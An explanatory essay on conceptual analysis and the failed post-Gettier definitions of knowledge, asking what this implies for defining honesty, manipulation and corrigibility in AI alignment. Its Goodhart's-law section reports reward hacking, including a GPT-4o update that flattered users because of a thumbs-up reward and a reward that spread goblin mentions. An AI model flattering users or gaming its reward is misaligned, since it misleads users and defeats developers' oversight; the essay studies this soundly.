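# The failure to define knowledge after Gettier, and what it suggests about defining honesty, manipulation and corrigibility

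## What a definition is for, and why alignment researchers want one

Conceptual analysis is the attempt to define a concept by giving conditions that fit every possible case of it. Philosophers have practised it since antiquity. In Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks what piety is and finds fault with each answer. The most famous modern failure is the attempt to define knowledge. In 1963 the American philosopher Edmund Gettier published a short paper against the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, and no replacement has won general agreement since. But the definition of computability that logicians gave in the 1930s, in what is now called the Church–Turing thesis, still stands. Both examples matter to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people actually want, because some alignment researchers hope to define notions such as honesty precisely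 enough to design a machine around the definition.

### Conditions and counterexamples

The stock example of a successful analysis is the traditional definition of a bachelor as an unmarried man, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) uses to introduce the subject. Being unmarried and being a man are each necessary, because nobody who lacks either one is a bachelor, and they are together sufficient, because anyone who meets both conditions is a bachelor. On the classical theory of concepts, most concepts that we express in a single word, including truth, freedom and justice, have necessary and sufficient conditions like these.

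Suppose someone proposes instead that a bachelor is an unmarried adult. This is false, because an unmarried woman meets the condition and is not a bachelor. Defining a bachelor as an unmarried man who lives alone also fails, because a single man who shares a flat with his brother is a bachelor but does not meet the condition. Each of these people is a counterexample, a case that a definition classifies wrongly. One counterexample is enough to refute a definition, however many bachelors fit it, because the definition is a claim about every possible case. The counterexample therefore does not have to be real, only coherently described, which is why philosophers spend so much time on invented stories.

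The evidence in such a story is the reader's judgement that the person described is, or is not, a bachelor. Nobody worries about relying on judgement for bachelors, but Kölbel (2021), in *Varieties of Conceptual Analysis*, sets out a dilemma for harder concepts. If the analyst wants to know about the concept that some group of people actually uses, the question is empirical, and one person's armchair judgements seem to be weak evidence. If the analyst stipulates the concept's rules, armchair reflection is enough, but the results may have no bearing on the justice or freedom that people were originally worried about. Kölbel answers that conceptual analysis comprises several methods, some empirical and some not, which can support each other. Which methods an analyst needs depends on what the definition is for.

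### Four aims

One aim of defining a word is to report what it ordinarily means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) calls such definitions descriptive, and a poor fit with existing usage counts against them. The strictest standard requires a definition to have the same sense as the word it defines, as "unmarried man" plausibly has the same sense as "bachelor".

A more modest aim is to fix the extension of a concept, the set of all things it applies to. "The first President of the United States" picks out only George Washington, even though his name doesn't mean that and someone else could have held the office first. The encyclopedia therefore distinguishes definitions with no actual counterexamples from the stronger kind that conceptual analysts want, which have no possible counterexamples.

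Chemists have another aim, which is to say what a thing consists of. John Locke contrasted the ordinary idea of gold as a yellow, malleable, fusible body of a certain weight with the hidden constitution on which those qualities depend. Finding that constitution requires studying gold itself, not the word "gold". The usual modern example is "Water is H₂O". On a widely held view, nothing could be water without being H₂O, so the definition has no counterexamples. It is still a bad report of ordinary meaning, since people talked competently about water for thousands of years before anyone had heard of hydrogen.

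The remaining aim is the one that matters most for engineering. Explication is the term of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap for replacing a vague concept by a precise one that is similar enough and more useful, without claiming that they are the same. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, describes two steps. The analyst first clarifies the old concept informally, with examples and by separating its different senses, and then gives explicit rules for the new one. Carnap set four requirements, all of them matters of degree:

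- Similarity: people can use the new concept in place of the old one in the contexts that matter.
- Exactness: the rules for using the new concept are more precise than those for the old.
- Fruitfulness: the new concept figures in many laws or generalizations.
- Simplicity: among candidates that do well on the other three, the simplest wins.

Carnap's example was the concept of fish, which in everyday use once included whales. Biologists replaced it with a concept that Carnap labelled *piscis*, roughly a cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate, which excludes whales. If this definition were meant to report the everyday concept, whales would be a counterexample and the definition would be wrong. Carnap accepted the mismatch because biologists can say more that is general and true about *piscis* than about everything that fishermen used to call fish. Brun points out that an inexact concept therefore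 has no single correct explication, but can have several that are better or worse for a given purpose.

Peter Strawson, a philosopher of ordinary language, objected that to replace the concept behind a philosophical problem is only "to change the subject". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, Carnap replied that many such problems arise from the vagueness of ordinary language, so a more precise language shows that they were never real problems rather than evading them. This is a good reply when the old question was muddled, but it is less comforting when people care about what the old concept described. If a company explicated "honest" as "never producing a sentence that contradicts the encyclopedia", the definition would be exact and simple, but it wouldn't give customers the protection from being misled that they wanted, because a careful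 selection of true sentences can be very misleading.

### Goodhart's law

A slightly wrong definition of honesty would do little harm in a seminar, but it becomes a problem when a system pursues it. Developers train AI models largely by scoring their outputs and adjusting the models towards whatever scores higher, and the score is almost always a stand-in for what the developers want. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, lists some common examples: user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing automated tests for working code.

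Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure of what was wanted once it is used as a target. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces it to a 1975 remark about monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart, which Keith Hoskin reworded and Marilyn Strathern popularized in the 1990s. In *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth illustrates the law with a story about a Soviet nail factory. Planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails it made, so it made huge quantities of tiny, useless ones. They then switched to rewarding total weight, and the factory made nails like lumps of steel.

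AI developers have had a similar problem. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update of its model GPT-4o that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to a combination of changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The signal was sensible, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one, and the new rewards weakened the older one that had kept flattery in check. The company's automated evaluations and user trials looked good before the release. Only some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, and OpenAI overruled them.

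A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) described a sillier case. The company had designed a reward to give its models an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, this reward tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins over answers to the same problem that did not. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The habit then spread to responses outside the personality, and it persisted in a later model because OpenAI had begun training that model before anyone found the cause.

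Optimizing for the wrong target is sometimes harmless. Majka and El-Mhamdi write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy. They represent optimization by looking only at cases where M exceeds a threshold m, then raising m without limit. If G and ξ both follow bell curves and G varies more than ξ, the expected value of the goal keeps rising. With variances of 4 and 1 and no correlation between the two, it approaches 0.8m. They call this case benign. M becomes useless for ranking the very best candidates, but selecting for higher M still yields more of the goal.

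The outcome is much worse if ξ has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme errors, though rare, are far more common than on a bell curve. A very high score then nearly always comes from a very large error. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, large errors also tend to accompany small values of the goal. For one choice of parameters, the expected value of the goal shrinks in proportion to 1/m², so doubling the required score cuts that value to a quarter. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a similar decline in language model experiments by Gao and colleagues (2023), where stronger optimization of a stand-in reward first improved performance by the true standard and then reduced it. A developer seldom knows in advance when performance will start to fall, because outside such experiments nobody can observe the goal and the error separately.

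### True Names

Wentworth's case for better definitions begins with a plan that Wentworth regards as obviously bad, in which people label actions or outcomes as good or bad and developers train an AI to pursue the good ones. The labellers will sometimes approve of things that only look good. Even if they never err, the system may learn a target that matches their labels during training but not elsewhere, much as evolution selected humans for reproduction and humans invented condoms. Both faults are hard to notice at first but become serious once a powerful system optimizes hard for the target it was given or the one it learned.

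Wentworth disagrees with the many people who conclude that every target is an imperfect stand-in and that Goodhart's law is inescapable. He gives an example from electronics, in which an engineer builds a secure device that gives off a faint radio signal, and makes sure that this signal has zero correlation with the signals inside. An adversary still recovers information using fourth-order statistics, which are averages of products of four readings, whereas correlation uses products of two. If the engineer had achieved zero mutual information between the radio signal and the internal signals, no adversary could have learned anything from the radio signal.

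A small case shows the difference. Let the internal signal X be −1, 0 or +1, each with probability 1/3. The device flips a fair coin before it emits anything, and the leak Y equals X on heads and −X on tails. The probabilities of the possible combinations are these:

| | Y = −1 | Y = 0 | Y = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = −1 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 |
| X = 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| X = +1 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 |

Both signals average zero. Their product XY is +1 in two of the corner cells and −1 in the other two, so it also averages zero, and the correlation is exactly zero. The leak doesn't show up in averages of three factors, such as X²Y, either. It appears with four factors. X²Y² averages 2/3, whereas for unrelated signals it would average 4/9, the product of the averages of X² and Y² (2/3 × 2/3). In practice the adversary just checks whether the radio is silent, because X is certainly 0 when it is and certainly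 nonzero when it isn't.

Mutual information measures how far the table departs from one in which the two signals have nothing to do with each other:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

The middle cell contributes 1/3 × log₂ 3, about 0.528 bits, to the sum. Each corner contributes 1/6 × log₂ 1.5, about 0.097 bits, and the empty cells contribute nothing. The total is about 0.918 of the 1.585 bits needed to specify X completely, so the engineer who checked only the correlation has revealed more than half of the secret.

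Mutual information is zero only if p(x,y) = p(x)p(y) for every x and y. In that case, no reading of the radio changes the odds on the internal signal, and no calculation on the readings can change them either. The guarantee has to cover all the internal signals jointly, because a leak can be independent of each of two secret bits and still reveal whether they match. It also covers only the radio, so an adversary might still learn the signal in another way, such as by bribing the engineer.

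Wentworth calls a formula of this sort a True Name, meaning a mathematical formulation of a concept that still works as intended under strong optimization. The proposed test is to show, by proof and by experiment, that systems which satisfy the formula also have the other properties people expect of the concept. In Carnap's terms, a True Name is an explication that must meet an unusually severe requirement. Carnap could exclude whales from the concept of fish because nothing in biology depended on including them. An optimizer in effect searches for counterexamples, so someone who writes its target can depart from the original concept only in ways that stay harmless under that search.

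Wentworth concedes that people have managed without True Names. Markets and reputation produced decent nails long before economists had a theory of either, and the one-time pad, a cipher that uses a random key once, was plainly secure before anyone could prove it. But people also repeatedly got markets and ciphers badly wrong, and with a powerful AI they might notice a mistake too late. That is a reason to want True Names. Mutual information proves that at least one exists, but it is weaker evidence that they exist for the concepts alignment researchers need, because "leaking information through a signal" was already close to a statement about probabilities before anyone formalized it, and "misleading a person" is much further from one.

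### Honesty, manipulation and corrigibility

The ideal would be a True Name for human values as a whole. Wentworth also mentions narrower substitutes, such as corrigibility, and much of the work on definitions in alignment concerns such narrower concepts. Honesty is, roughly, not asserting what one believes to be false and not misleading others. Manipulation is influencing people in illegitimate ways. Corrigibility is accepting, and not undermining, correction and shutdown by human overseers.

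These glosses are good enough for conversation, but each contains a word ("misleading", "illegitimate", "undermining") that needs explaining about as much as the concept itself. If these concepts resemble computability, a patient search could produce definitions that developers can safely give to an optimizer. But if they are more like knowledge, every definition will have counterexamples like Gettier's, and developers will have to build systems that remain safe when the definition is wrong.

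## Definitions of knowledge and the counterexamples to them

Gettier's target was a definition of knowing that something is the case, as when Susan knows that Alyssa is a musician. Knowing Alyssa herself, or knowing how to ride a bicycle, may need a separate account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) gives the definition in three conditions. A person S knows a proposition p if and only if:

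1. p is true;
2. S believes p; and
3. S is justified in believing p.

One definition of knowledge is justified true belief, or JTB. Most proposals to replace it keep the truth and belief conditions and change the rest.

### What the three conditions are for

Hardly any epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge) dispute that knowledge requires truth. For example, nobody knows that Hillary Clinton won the 2016 American presidential election, because she lost, however sure some people were the day before that she would win.

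The belief condition has had a few more critics. In 1966, Colin Radford described a quiz contestant, Albert, who is asked when Queen Elizabeth I died. He correctly answers 1603, but thinks he is guessing. He also gets most of the other questions right, so he evidently learned some history and still remembers it. Radford concluded that Albert knows the date without believing it. Opponents reply either that Albert does believe it without realizing, or that he doesn't know it.

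The justification condition is meant to exclude lucky guesses. If William flips a coin and feels certain for no reason that it will land tails, he doesn't know that it will, even if it does. Socrates makes a similar point in Plato's *Theaetetus* about a jury that believes something true only because a lawyer persuaded it with tricks. Epistemologists disagree about what makes a belief justified. Internalists think justification depends only on the believer's mental states, such as the evidence he is aware of. Externalists think it can also depend on facts he may know nothing about, such as how often his way of forming beliefs leads to true ones.

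JTB was a fairly new definition when Gettier refuted it in 1963, though textbooks often present it as the view of nearly everyone since Plato. Verhaegh (2025), in *Justified True Belief*, examined nine English-language textbooks on the theory of knowledge from 1899 to 1959 and found few attempts to define knowledge. Many philosophers of the period denied that knowledge was a kind of belief. They thought of knowing as the mind's direct grasp of an object, and they cited Plato as an authority for keeping it apart from belief. A. J. Ayer proposed something close to JTB in a 1947 lecture, A. D. Woozley did much the same in 1949, and by 1952 Gilbert Ryle could say that such definitions were in vogue. The record of failed attempts to define knowledge is therefore shorter than is often assumed.

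The counterexamples are older than the definition. The Indian philosopher Dharmottara, writing around 770, imagined people who look for water on a hot day and think they see some. They are seeing a mirage, but when they reach the spot they find water under a rock. In the fourteenth century, Peter of Mantua described someone who sees Plato running nearby, mistakes him for Socrates and concludes that Socrates is running, which happens to be true because Socrates is running in Rome.

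### Gettier's two cases

In the first counterexample in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963), Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith himself will get the job, and without knowing it, he also has ten coins in his pocket. So his conclusion is true and he is justified in believing it, but Gettier thinks it clear that he doesn't know it, because it is true due to his own coins and he based it on a count of Jones's.

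In the second case, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. Jones has had one for as long as Smith can remember, and has just offered Smith a lift in one. Smith has no idea where another friend, Brown, is, but he picks three place names at random and forms a proposition with each, including "Either Jones owns a Ford, or Brown is in Barcelona". An either-or statement is true if at least one of its parts is true, so all three follow from the proposition that Jones owns a Ford, and Smith accepts them on that basis. But Jones no longer owns a Ford and is driving a rented car, while Brown, by coincidence, is in Barcelona. The proposition about Barcelona is therefore true, and Smith is justified in believing it, but again he doesn't seem to know it.

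Gettier stated the two assumptions his cases depend on. The first is that a person can be justified in believing something false. The second is that if a person is justified in believing P, correctly deduces Q from P, and accepts Q as a result, then that person is also justified in believing Q.

A defender of JTB could reject either assumption. If justification had to guarantee truth, Smith would not be justified in believing that Jones owns a Ford, and the cases could not arise. But our evidence about the world hardly ever guarantees anything, and as Turri points out in *In Gettier's wake*, people would then know almost nothing about their surroundings, the past or the future. The assumption about inference seems more doubtful, because the risks of error add up when claims are combined. Suppose that justification requires a probability of at least 0.9. If two independent claims each have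 a probability of 0.9, the probability that both are true is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so a person could be justified in believing each claim but not in believing both together. Gettier's inferences avoid this problem because each one starts from a single proposition for which Smith has strong evidence, and whatever follows from a proposition is at least as probable as the proposition itself.

A Gettier case is now any case in which a belief is justified but true by luck, so that most people who consider it deny that it is knowledge. Such cases are easy to make up. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* retells one from Brian Skyrms, in which a pyromaniac believes, on excellent evidence, that his next match will light. The match is faulty and lights only because of a freak burst of radiation at that moment.

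### False grounds, causes and defeaters

In both of Gettier's cases, Smith reasons from something false. Within months, Michael Clark suggested that this alone explained why Smith lacks knowledge. Clark's definition adds to JTB the condition that S's grounds for believing p, and the grounds for those grounds, must all be true. Philosophers call this the "no false lemmas" condition, a lemma being an intermediate step in an argument. Smith fails it in both cases, because Jones will not get the job in the first and does not own a Ford in the second.

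Some counterexamples involve no reasoning. James is sitting in a park and sees what looks like a dog in a field. It is actually a robot that nobody could distinguish from a dog by looking, but a real dog is lying out of sight a few feet from it. James's belief that there is a dog in the field is true and justified, and it seems to come directly from what he sees rather than from a false premise. A defender of Clark can answer that James does rely on a falsehood, namely that the thing he sees is a dog.

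That answer does not help with the Barn County case, which Goldman made famous in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (1976). Henry is driving through the countryside when he sees a barn and believes that it is one. He happens to be looking at a real barn, but he doesn't know that the district is full of papier-mâché fronts that look exactly like barns from the road. Everything he relies on seems to be true, yet Goldman expects us to withdraw the claim that he knows it is a barn. Turri notes in *Is Knowledge Justified True Belief?* that intuitions about the case are divided, which makes it less decisive than Gettier's own cases.

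The condition also excludes too much. In Keith Lehrer's example, Smith believes that someone in his office owns a Ford because he thinks Jones and Brown each own one. He is right about Jones but wrong about Brown, so one of his grounds is false, yet he surely knows that someone in the office owns a Ford. Limiting the condition to essential grounds would handle Lehrer's example, but probably not one from Turri. A man sees a woman's ultramarine dress, mistakes the color for indigo and concludes that the dress isn't scarlet. He knows that it isn't scarlet, even though his only ground for thinking so is false.

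*A Causal Theory of Knowing* (Goldman, 1967) argues that Smith lacks knowledge because the fact that makes his belief true, Brown's being in Barcelona, has nothing to do with why he holds it. If Smith had read a letter from Brown with a Barcelona postmark, he would have known. Goldman therefore proposes that S knows an empirical truth p if and only if the fact that p is causally connected in an "appropriate" way to S's belief that p. The connection can involve perception, memory, sound inference or a combination of them. The fact need not cause the belief, since both may have a common cause. If a friend tells you on Sunday that she will go into town on Monday, and she does, her intention causes both the trip and your belief about it, so you can know about the trip in advance.

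In Goldman's test case, someone sees old lava around a mountain and infers that the mountain once erupted. He knows this if the eruption left the lava there. But suppose someone cleared all the lava away, and a century later a prankster who had never heard of the eruption put more there. The observer's belief is still true and justified, but he doesn't know, because the eruption didn't cause his belief.

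A causal chain from the fact to the belief is not enough for knowledge either. In one example, a reporter sends in a true story, the printer mistakenly adds the word "not", and a careless reader misses it and believes the truth. The fact caused the belief, but only because the two mistakes cancelled out. Goldman therefore required that a person who infers p correctly reconstruct the important links in the chain. In another respect, his definition is less demanding than JTB often was, because it doesn't require people to be able to state their evidence. Goldman knows that Lincoln was born in 1809, for example, but may have forgotten where he read it.

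Barn County is also a counterexample to the causal theory, as Goldman pointed out, because the barn causes Henry's belief in the normal way. The counterexample works only if Henry doesn't know that he is seeing a barn. The word "appropriate" is a more general weakness. Goldman identified perception and memory by pointing to typical examples, and left the list of appropriate processes open in case we later decide that another process, such as extrasensory perception, produces knowledge. That makes it hard to apply the definition to a new process without first deciding whether the process produces knowledge. The theory also applies only to empirical knowledge, since numbers don't seem to cause anything. It has still had a large influence outside epistemology. A Harvard University course handout (2025) notes that standard arguments against the existence of abstract mathematical objects often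 rely on a causal theory of knowledge.

In 1969, Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson proposed that a justification yields knowledge only if no truth defeats it. They started by defining a defeater as a true statement q such that S's evidence together with q would no longer justify S's belief. "Jones does not own a Ford" defeats Smith's justification in this way.

The trouble is that some truths are misleading. A professor sees a student, Tom Grabit, steal a library book. Elsewhere Tom's mother says that Tom's twin brother John did it, but she is a pathological liar. It is true that she said so, and a professor who had heard only that much would no longer be justified in blaming Tom. Yet he knows what he saw. According to Hauptli (2013), in *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Lehrer & Paxson*, Lehrer and Paxson therefore added that q defeats S's justification only if S is completely justified in believing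 q to be false. Smith is completely justified in thinking that Jones owns a Ford, so the truth that Jones doesn't own one still counts. The professor has no reason to hold any view about what Mrs Grabit said, so her statement doesn't. (A further clause deals with a technical problem about irrelevant statements.)

Another case in Hauptli's notes, from Jack Crumley, shows why the revised definition of a defeater may not be enough. A priest officiates at the wedding of two of your friends. Unknown to everyone present, the bishop has gone mad and denounced the priest as a fraud. You know the priest well, so you plausibly have every right to believe that no bishop has denounced him. If so, the denunciation meets even the revised definition, yet you still seem to know that your friends are married.

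A natural response is to let further truths restore a defeated justification, as "The bishop is mad" would. Turri shows that this brings back the original problem. "Jones does not own a Ford" defeats Smith's justification for believing that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. But "Brown is in Barcelona" is also true, and it restores support for Smith's belief because it entails the either-or statement. This version of the definition therefore still counts Smith's belief as knowledge.

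### Reliability, sensitivity and safety

Several philosophers replaced justification with something a believer need not be aware of. In its simplest form, reliabilism defines knowledge as true belief produced by a process that mostly yields true beliefs. Fred Dretske liked this kind of view partly because it allows for dogs and frogs to know things without weighing evidence.

Whether reliabilism excludes Gettier's cases depends on how one describes the process. Smith's belief about Barcelona comes from careful deduction on good evidence, which is reliable, but it also comes from deduction from a false premise, which isn't. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman argued in 1998 that reliabilists have no principled way to choose among such descriptions. Turri adds a case in which the process looks reliable under any reasonable description. Shep looks across a field, sees a dog disguised as a sheep and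 concludes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, hidden behind the dog. So far this is an ordinary Gettier case, but suppose that the dog follows Shep around, appears to him only when a real sheep is nearby, and keeps every other sheep lookalike away from him. Shep's method then always leads him to a true conclusion, yet he still seems not to know that there is a sheep in the field.

Under Goldman's 1976 theory, S knows that p only if S can tell the situation in which p is true from any relevant alternative in which p is false. Being right most of the time isn't enough. If Judy's twin Trudy is a relevant possibility, someone who sees Judy in the street knows that it is Judy only if he wouldn't have mistaken Trudy for her. Henry doesn't know that he is seeing a barn, because he can't tell a barn from a papier-mâché front, and in that district a front is a relevant possibility.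 Goldman then asks whether a front would still be a relevant possibility if the only fakes were in Sweden, or if a single fake had once stood there and was gone. He leaves the question open and leans towards the view that the meaning of "know" doesn't settle it.

Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that knowledge must be sensitive to the truth, meaning that if p were false, S would not believe p. He added a converse condition, that if p were true in slightly different circumstances, S would still believe it. Philosophers assess such statements using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. To test sensitivity, they look at the worlds most like the actual one among those where p is false. Smith's belief about the coins is insensitive because, if he had been carrying nine coins, he would still have believed that the man who would get the job had ten.

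Nozick raised a problem with the simple version of his account. A grandmother sees that her grandson is well when he visits her. If he were ill or dead, the family would tell her that he was fine, to spare her feelings, so she would still believe that he was well. Yet she knows that he is well, because she can see him. Nozick therefore held the method fixed and asked what she would believe if her grandson were unwell and she judged by looking at him.

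That repair doesn't help with a case from Saul Kripke. Suppose all the fake barns in Henry's district are green, all the real ones are red, and Henry is looking at a red barn. His belief that he sees a red barn is sensitive, because no fake could have produced it, but his belief that he sees a barn is not, because a green fake would have fooled him. So on the sensitivity account, Henry knows that he sees a red barn but doesn't know that he sees a barn.

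This is a failure of closure, the principle that people know whatever they competently deduce from what they know. A more famous failure concerns scepticism. George knows he has hands, because he would have noticed if he had lost them. He doesn't know that he isn't a handless victim of a demon who feeds him false experiences, because he would believe exactly the same things if he were. Nozick accepted this result and thought it explained why sceptical arguments are so hard to answer, but most epistemologists took it as a reason to drop sensitivity.

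In 1999 Ernest Sosa reversed the condition, requiring that a belief be safe. A belief is safe if it is true in all nearby possible worlds where S holds it. If no world much like ours contains deceiving demons, George's belief that he isn't the victim of a deceiving demon is safe. Smith's belief about the coins is unsafe, because he could easily have had nine.

Smith's other belief is harder to exclude. Suppose Brown is serving a long prison sentence in Barcelona. He is then in Barcelona in every nearby world, so Smith's either-or belief is safe, but it is as lucky as before. A safety theorist can reply that safety depends on what the believer's method could easily have produced, and that Smith's could easily have produced a false belief, such as the one about Boston. The case of the dog that follows Shep around is still a counterexample, because the dog protects his method as well.

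Juan Comesaña argued in 2005 that some knowledge isn't safe, meaning that a person can know something even though their belief could easily have been false. In his example, the host of a Halloween party asks Judy to give every guest the same directions, which are correct. But the host wants to keep Michael away, and will move the party if Judy sees him. One guest nearly comes dressed as Michael, in a costume good enough to fool Judy, but wears something else at the last minute. Judy gives him the directions, and he seems to know where the party is. If he had worn the costume, the host would have moved the party and his belief would have been false.

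A safety theorist can say that the world with the Michael costume isn't nearby in the relevant sense, but then has to say what the relevant sense is. Timothy Williamson, who rejects the search for a definition, says that one may have to decide whether a person knows before deciding whether the belief is safe. This is a serious problem for someone who does want a definition, because "nearby" has much the same role here as "appropriate" and "relevant" have in Goldman's theories.

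### Knowledge as an achievement

Sosa's later work compares a belief to an archer's shot. A shot is accurate if it hits the target and adroit if it shows skill. Suppose an expert shoots well, but a gust blows the arrow off course and another blows it back onto the target. The shot is accurate and adroit, but it isn't what Sosa calls apt, because it didn't hit the target through the archer's skill. Sosa defines knowledge as apt belief, which is belief that is true because of the believer's competence. Smith's belief isn't apt, because he reasons well from misleading evidence and reaches a truth by coincidence, not through his competence.

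In John Greco's version, a person who knows earns credit for believing the truth, and in Turri's, the person's having a true belief manifests cognitive power. Such accounts define knowledge by the relation between competence and truth, rather than adding a clause to JTB. They therefore appear to escape Linda Zagzebski's general method for producing counterexamples, published in 1994.

Barn County is a problem for Sosa's account because Henry uses good eyesight to correctly identify a real barn. One reply is that Henry lacks the ability to recognize barns in a district like that one. Sosa instead accepts that Henry knows, but says he lacks a further and better state called reflective knowledge. Accepting that Henry knows seems tolerable, since intuitions about the case vary so much.

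In 2007, Jennifer Lackey raised a problem that may be harder. A visitor to Chicago asks the first person he meets for directions and gets excellent ones. He now knows the way, but most of the credit seems to belong to the passer-by. If we lower the standard until the visitor earns enough credit for knowledge, it is hard to explain why Smith, who reasoned with some care, doesn't earn enough too.

The table lists the main proposals in order of appearance.

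| Definition | What knowledge requires | Cases it wrongly includes | Cases it wrongly excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTB | Justified true belief | Ten coins; Barcelona | Albert's quiz answer (disputed) |
| No false lemmas, 1963 | JTB, with every ground true | Robot dog (disputed); Barn County | Two Fords in the office; ultramarine dress |
| Causal theory, 1967 | An appropriate causal link between fact and belief | Barn County | None in its intended, empirical range |
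| No defeaters, 1969 | JTB that no truth defeats | Barcelona, if further truths can restore a justification | Tom Grabit, on the first version; the mad bishop |
| Reliabilism, 1970s | True belief from a reliable process | Barn County; the helpful dog | Depends on how one describes the process |
| Sensitivity, 1981 | If p were false, S would not believe it | The red barn; the helpful dog | The grandmother, on the simple version; not being a demon's victim |
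| Safety, 1999 | JTB that is true in all nearby worlds where S believes it | The helpful dog; Brown in prison, on the simple version | The Halloween guest |
| Apt belief, 2007 | Belief that is true because of competence | Barn County (Sosa accepts this) | Directions in Chicago |

The later definitions improve on the earlier ones in some ways. Defining knowledge as apt belief gives the usual verdict on both of Gettier's own cases, and the examples that cause problems for it are either contested or rather different from Gettier's. But none of the proposed definitions has won general agreement.

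### Philosophers who think a definition can succeed

According to Weinberg's *Knowledge, Noise, and Curve-fitting*, David Lewis named Gödel's and Gettier's as two possible examples of a conclusive refutation in philosophy. Brian Weatherson doubts that Gettier's was conclusive. His *What Good are Counterexamples?* (2003) begins by contrasting the theory of knowledge with ethics. Utilitarians think that the right action is the one with the best consequences, and they know that this could mean punishing an innocent person. The example counts against utilitarianism, but few philosophers think it immediately refutes the theory. By contrast, a single story about Smith is supposed to refute JTB.

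Weatherson sees no good reason for the difference. People have strong and mistaken intuitions about probability and logic, and for thousands of years many of them found slavery acceptable. A philosophical theory should therefore do well on balance at four things:

- It should agree with most intuitions about cases, especially the strong ones.
- It should not have unacceptable theoretical consequences.
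- It should define a theoretically significant concept in other significant terms.
- It should be simple.

The definition of knowledge as justified true belief does badly on the first of these because of Gettier's counterexamples, but Weatherson thinks it may do better than its rivals on the other three.

Weatherson uses a theory of meaning from Lewis to answer the objection that someone who says Smith knows has just changed the meaning of "know". On this theory, a word means whatever property best combines fitting the way people use the word with being natural, that is, simple and important rather than gerrymandered. That is why people who called whales fish were wrong about whales, and were not speaking correctly in a language of their own. If decades of work since 1963 have turned up no natural property that closely fits our use of "know", the nearest natural property may be justified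 true belief, and the word may have meant that all along.

Weatherson's claim is bolder than Carnap's about fish. Carnap admitted that he was replacing the everyday concept, but Weatherson argues that JTB could be the correct account of the concept we already have, in which case our intuitions about Smith are mistaken. Weatherson doesn't fully endorse that conclusion, and calls it possible "although perhaps not likely".

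The paper ends with an objection from Peter Klein that Weatherson finds compelling at first sight. Gettier's cases suggest that there are two quite different ways to have a justified true belief, one in which the justification is connected with the truth and one in which they coincide by accident. If so, justified true belief is a gerrymandered property, like being either a barn or a bishop, and the theory that knowledge is justified true belief loses the advantage that was supposed to outweigh the counterexamples. The objection is good because grouping unlike things together is a defect by Weatherson's own standards. Turri, who also examines Weatherson's defence, concludes that knowledge is not justified true belief.

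Other philosophers have defended simple definitions by disputing the verdicts on the counterexamples. Stephen Hetherington holds that Smith does know, though only barely, and that we wrongly deny this because he came so close to error. Crispin Sartwell holds that knowledge is merely true belief, since inquiry aims at true belief and justification is only a sign that we have reached it. Few philosophers have accepted either view. In 1990, Edward Craig asked instead what people need the concept of knowledge for. He answered that it helps them identify reliable informants, and he was willing to accept some counterexamples to an account based on that purpose.

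Those who still want a definition that fits the cases mostly work with safety, competence or both. Duncan Pritchard combines them, holding that S knows p when S's true belief is safe and its safe success is due to a significant degree to S's cognitive abilities. The safety condition excludes Henry, who has the ability but whose belief isn't safe, and the ability condition excludes Shep, whose belief is safe because of his helpful dog. The Halloween guest remains a problem because Pritchard's definition still requires safety. Lackey's visitor to Chicago also makes it hard to say how much credit is "significant".

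## The view that knowledge is primitive

By the 1990s some philosophers had begun to suspect that the counterexamples would never run out. Zagzebski (1994), in *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems*, argued that any definition of knowledge as true belief plus something else will face Gettier cases, and she explained how to produce them. Williamson (2000), in *A State of Mind*, argued more radically that knowledge is a primitive concept, one that nobody can define in simpler terms without circularity, and that philosophers should never have expected a definition.

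### Zagzebski's recipe

Gettier's Barcelona case combines two accidents, Smith's bad luck about Jones's car and his good luck about where Brown is. Zagzebski's recipe produces the same pattern for any definition made up of truth, belief and some further condition:

1. Describe a belief that meets every condition except truth. The support for it should be as strong as the definition requires, and it should be false only through bad luck.
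2. Change the story so that the belief is true after all, through an accident that has nothing to do with the person's reasons for holding it.

The person's reasons haven't changed, so the belief still meets the further condition, and now it is also true. The definition therefore classifies it as knowledge. But it is a Gettier case, because the person is right only by chance.

Zagzebski applies the recipe to the definition of knowledge as justified true belief that no truth defeats. A doctor has a patient with every symptom of virus X. No other known virus produces those symptoms, and a blood test shows a very high level of antibodies against X, so she concludes that he has virus X. All her evidence is true, and no evidence within her reach counts significantly against the conclusion. But she is wrong, because an unknown virus is causing the symptoms, and the patient's unusual biochemistry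 has kept his antibodies high since an old infection. For the recipe's second step, suppose that the patient has just caught virus X, too recently for it to affect his symptoms or his antibodies. The doctor's belief is now true, but she doesn't know that he has the virus, because the new infection has nothing to do with her evidence.

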